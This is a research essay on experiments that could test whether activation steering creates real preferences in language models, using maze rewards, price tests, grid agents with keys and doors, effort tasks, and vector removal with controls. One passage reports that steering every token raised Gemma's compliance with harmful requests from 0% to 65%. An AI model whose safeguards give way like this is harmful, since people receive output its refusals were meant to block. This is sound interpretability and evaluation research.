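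Even a clear success would leave a rival explanation. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that a mechanism called the successor representation can also account for the classic results. Such a system stores which outcomes usually follow an action and looks up their current value. It adjusts when an outcome loses its value, but not when the steps leading to that outcome change. To test for this, researchers could add a condition in which the photographs are genuine but the model learns that K now searches the recipe archive.

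### Using steering as the reward

Another proposal makes steering the consequence of an action. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews the evidence that language models have states that work like pleasure and pain, and suggests a test in a maze with three kinds of tile, which the researchers call gold, mould and path. The model sees the tiles only as emojis with no obvious good or bad meaning. The researchers steer it strongly in the positive direction when it moves onto gold, strongly in the negative direction for mould, and slightly in the negative direction for path. They give no feedback in words. After a while they stop steering and check whether the model still seeks out gold and avoids mould. They then repeat the training with the steering for gold and mould swapped, which should reverse the model's choices.

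Williams designed this for directions that might represent pleasantness, but it would also work for the preference vector. If steering only changes the tone or makes certain words more likely, the model has little reason to learn which tile to seek. The main problem, as with OLMo's control of its own steering, is that the model might be reacting to the gloomy text it has written rather than to the steering itself. For a related test with buttons, Williams suggests having the model choose without writing anything in between, or inserting the same fixed text every time.

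### Raising the price

To measure how strongly a model favours a railway task, researchers can offer more points for the alternative. Suppose an unsteered model switches to the alternative as soon as it offers more points than the railway task, and each extra point lowers the log-odds of picking the railway task by 0.1. Steering that adds 1.39 to the log-odds would then move the switching point to about 14 extra points (1.39/0.1 = 13.9). If steering had instead damaged the model so that it could no longer compare numbers, its choices would hardly change as the alternative offered more points.

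A higher switching point doesn't rule out association, though. A constant push towards the word "railway" would also add 1.39 at every price, which in the formula is the same as a constant extra value for the outcome. The test therefore has to use options that affect railways without mentioning them. If the model favours railways, steering should raise the price it will pay for a tax on lorry freight and lower the price it will pay for abolishing that tax. On the association and style readings, neither price should change much, although on the style reading the model might complain more about the cost.

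Giving up points that exist only in a prompt is also a weak deterrent. The experiment could instead require work, such as completing more forms before each railway task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes similar tests of human motivation, in which people have to do more and more work for each further reward of the same size.

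### New means to the same end

The closest precedent for a test of new means is *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026). They had gpt-oss-20b move one step at a time through square grids towards a goal, and compared its moves with the shortest routes. The agent could see the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. There were 3,000 runs in total, with ten grids for each combination of size and density and ten runs on each grid.

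The agent made the best move about 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, so the agent hadn't just learned to favour a particular layout or direction.

They also added keys and doors:

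| Grid | Result |
|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way and the key opens it | The agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run |
| There is a key but no door | It picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key |
| There are two equally short routes, one with a useless key | It picked up the key in 67% of runs |

In the last of these, an agent that ignored the key would be expected to pick it up in about half the runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The same agent could therefore use a key when it needed one and move towards a key because of that association when it didn't. A steering experiment has to be able to detect both behaviours.

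Some of the agent's wrong moves might have been right given what it believed about the grid. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the activations. A small neural network got up to 76% of squares right, compared with 39% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. It placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average. On the decoded maps, 82.5% of the agent's moves were the best available. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 58% were right on the decoded map. Some wrong moves would look right on any inaccurate map, so the share of errors that came from mistaken beliefs is probably below 58%.

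The activations also changed while the agent reasoned. The accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% to 60%, but another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (guessing would give 25%). The agent seems to have turned information about the grid into a decision.

The probes don't establish that the agent used this information. Arghal and colleagues copied in activations from grids with the agent or goal in a different place. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced all layers at once, either at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. Replacing a single layer at the tokens they had probed had no effect. The goal also came from the prompt, so the results show how well the agent pursues a goal it was given.

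A steering version would leave the goal out of the prompt, which would say only that the agent may collect one of two objects in the grid. These could be a model train and a cookbook. The researchers would steer with the railway vector, then lock the train behind a door and put the key elsewhere. They would also put a railway poster in a dead end.

If steering has made the agent want the train, it should fetch the key when the door is locked and mostly ignore the key when the door is open. If the association reading is right, the agent should approach the poster as well as the train, but it would have no reason to fetch the key. If the style reading is right, it should take the same route as an unsteered agent. Agents sometimes collect keys they don't need, so key collection would be evidence of wanting the train only if steered agents did it more often than unsteered ones.

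The grid should stay fully visible, because an agent's path can't show what its goal is if the agent is lost. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid, gpt-oss-20b and the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking revisited places they had already been and entered dead ends they had already seen, though newer models may do better.

### Effort for a steered outcome

Zhou and Ackerman found that attractive prizes didn't improve a model's writing, but their two prompts had to name different prizes. With steering, researchers could use the same prompt in both runs. In one run they would add the preference vector to the words that describe the prize, and in the other they would subtract it. They would switch the steering off before the model started work.

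They should steer only those words. When Gilg and colleagues added the vector to every token, Gemma's compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 65%. A model that is more willing to do whatever it is asked might work harder for any prize.

Everitt and colleagues' tasks would give a better measure of effort than judging essays. In one, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. To separate effort from ability, the researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only task. They then calculated

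goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose two randomly chosen blocks make a 15 cm tower on average, and a model that can measure well enough to build an 18 cm tower builds a 17 cm one. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. Most of the eight models from 2025 and earlier scored below 1 on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. These scores had room to rise, so an attractive prize could have had a visible effect.

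In another task, a tower of 15 blocks collapses partway through, and the model can rebuild it or give up. If steering makes the model want the prize more, the model should measure more carefully and rebuild more often. The association reading doesn't predict this, because the blocks are unrelated to the prize. Under the style reading, the model might sound more eager but take the same number of measurements.

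Everitt and colleagues warn that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a model that takes a hundred measurements may be looping rather than determined. One way to tell is to check whether it stops when more measurements are unlikely to change its answer. Steering also doesn't rule out that training has taught the model to work equally hard regardless of the reward.

### Removing the direction

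Removing the preference vector hardly changed Gemma's choices, which Williams takes to mean that the vector is at most part of the mechanism behind them. Gilg and colleagues say that researchers would need to remove several directions at once to find out whether the removal was too small to matter.

A preference created by a prompt would be a better target than Gemma's choices in general. Telling Gemma "You adore cheese" changes both its choices and its score along the vector. Researchers could give this instruction, remove the vector and the other directions that track the change, and see whether Gemma still favours the cheese problem. If the preference depends on those directions, Gemma should go back to choosing the cheese problem at the usual rate, with no change in its skill at maths. If the directions only track the preference, Gemma should keep choosing the cheese problem. If the association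 reading is right about the railway vector, removing that vector should reduce talk of railways but not change choices between silent policies.

Removing many directions damages a model whatever they represent, so the comparison should be with removing equally many random ones.

In a related experiment, Shih and colleagues tested whether steering leaves a lasting state behind. In two models and four word tasks, they added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The effect survived only when they subtracted the vector at layers so late that unrelated vectors also began to change the answer. They found no sign that the vector quickly set up a self-sustaining state. The same procedure with the preference vector would show at which layer Gemma's choice stops depending on it.

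### Controls

Every test needs three comparison vectors. A random vector reveals what any disturbance would do, but Shih and colleagues' results for Qwen showed that random vectors aren't enough on their own. A same-topic vector, made by contrasting neutral texts about railways with texts on other subjects, shows the effect of the topic without any liking for it. A style vector changes only how the model writes. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) includes a suitable target, answers full of emojis.

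The comparison vectors must have the same length as the vector being tested. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that longer vectors had stronger effects and that equalizing the lengths removed much of the difference. But vectors of equal length can still disrupt a model by different amounts, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also matched its controls by how much they changed the model's output on unrelated prompts. At 109 settings fixed in advance, the real vectors had an average effect of 0.124 in the intended direction, while random vectors, vectors made from shuffled labels and vectors matched for disruption all stayed near zero. This is encouraging for steering in general, but a particular vector can still fail. In *SteerCheck* (2026), which audits steering at matched disruption, three of the four planned comparisons passed and one, in Qwen, failed.

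Researchers should choose the strengths on separate prompts and then keep them fixed. *Where Steering Signals Come From* tries many layers and strengths and reports the best result, which makes sense for measuring how well steering can work. Doing the same in a test of preference would be misleading, because with 20 independent settings and a 5% chance of a false positive at each, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers should still test more than one strength, because Hewitt found a direction whose effect changed completely with its strength.

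Experiments should also control for where the vector is applied. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma long prompts that hid an ethical problem in a routine business request, and harmless versions of the same prompts. Subtracting the preference vector from the passage in a harmless version that corresponded to the problematic one made Gemma report an invented problem 49% of the time. When they steered a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the prompt, the rate was 2%.

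Four further checks concern the answers themselves:

| Check | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Show every pair of options in both orders | A steered model that always answers "A" |
| Test coherence in the same format as the experiment | Damage that looks like a choice |
| Have a program record the letter or tool call, without the justification | A judge swayed by the model's tone |
| Report refusals separately for each condition | A change in which questions the model answers |

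The format of an experiment affects coherence because steering more of the text does more damage. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma at a strength of 10% of the typical activation length. About 90% of its answers were still coherent when they steered only the words of the two tasks, but 97% were incoherent when they steered every token in open conversation, at a slightly later layer.

Experimenters can also compare the railway vector with an instruction such as "You love railways". If the instruction reproduces every effect of the vector, the tests can't show whether steering created a preference or a role. Schulz and Scheuber note that when the prompt is the same in every condition, a difference can't come from the model continuing different prompts in predictable ways. But the vector might still activate a character the model learned from text. Williams suggests steering towards different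 characters and checking whether the apparent preference changes too.

### What a null result would mean

A null result for steering is informative only if the test could have detected a preference. We can check this with the same instruction, because a model told to promote railways should choose the tax on lorry freight more often. If it doesn't, the silent policies are too obscure for the test to detect a preference.

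The number of choices also matters. With 100 choices for each kind of policy, the 95% interval around a rate of 50% runs from about 40% to 60%, so the experiment could miss a sizeable effect. With 1,000 choices, the interval narrows to about 47% to 53%.

If both checks succeed and steering increases the pull of mention but not of promotion, that would be good evidence that this vector works by association in this model at these strengths. It wouldn't show that the model is indifferent to railways, because its preferences might depend on other directions, or on a combination that no single vector can reproduce. If steering changed neither number, the vector might be ineffective, like the one that failed to steer Qwen-3.5-122B.

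Null results in the later tests support narrower conclusions. If a steered agent ignores the key to the locked door, it may be indifferent to the train or bad at planning, so the test should use an agent that reliably fetches keys when the prompt sets the goal, as gpt-oss-20b did. If a model keeps using K after learning about the forgeries, and still knows what K returns, its use of K doesn't depend on the value of the photographs. If a model works no harder for a steered prize, it may still favour that prize whenever its answer decides who gets it. A null result is least informative in the removal test, because the model may store the same evaluation elsewhere.
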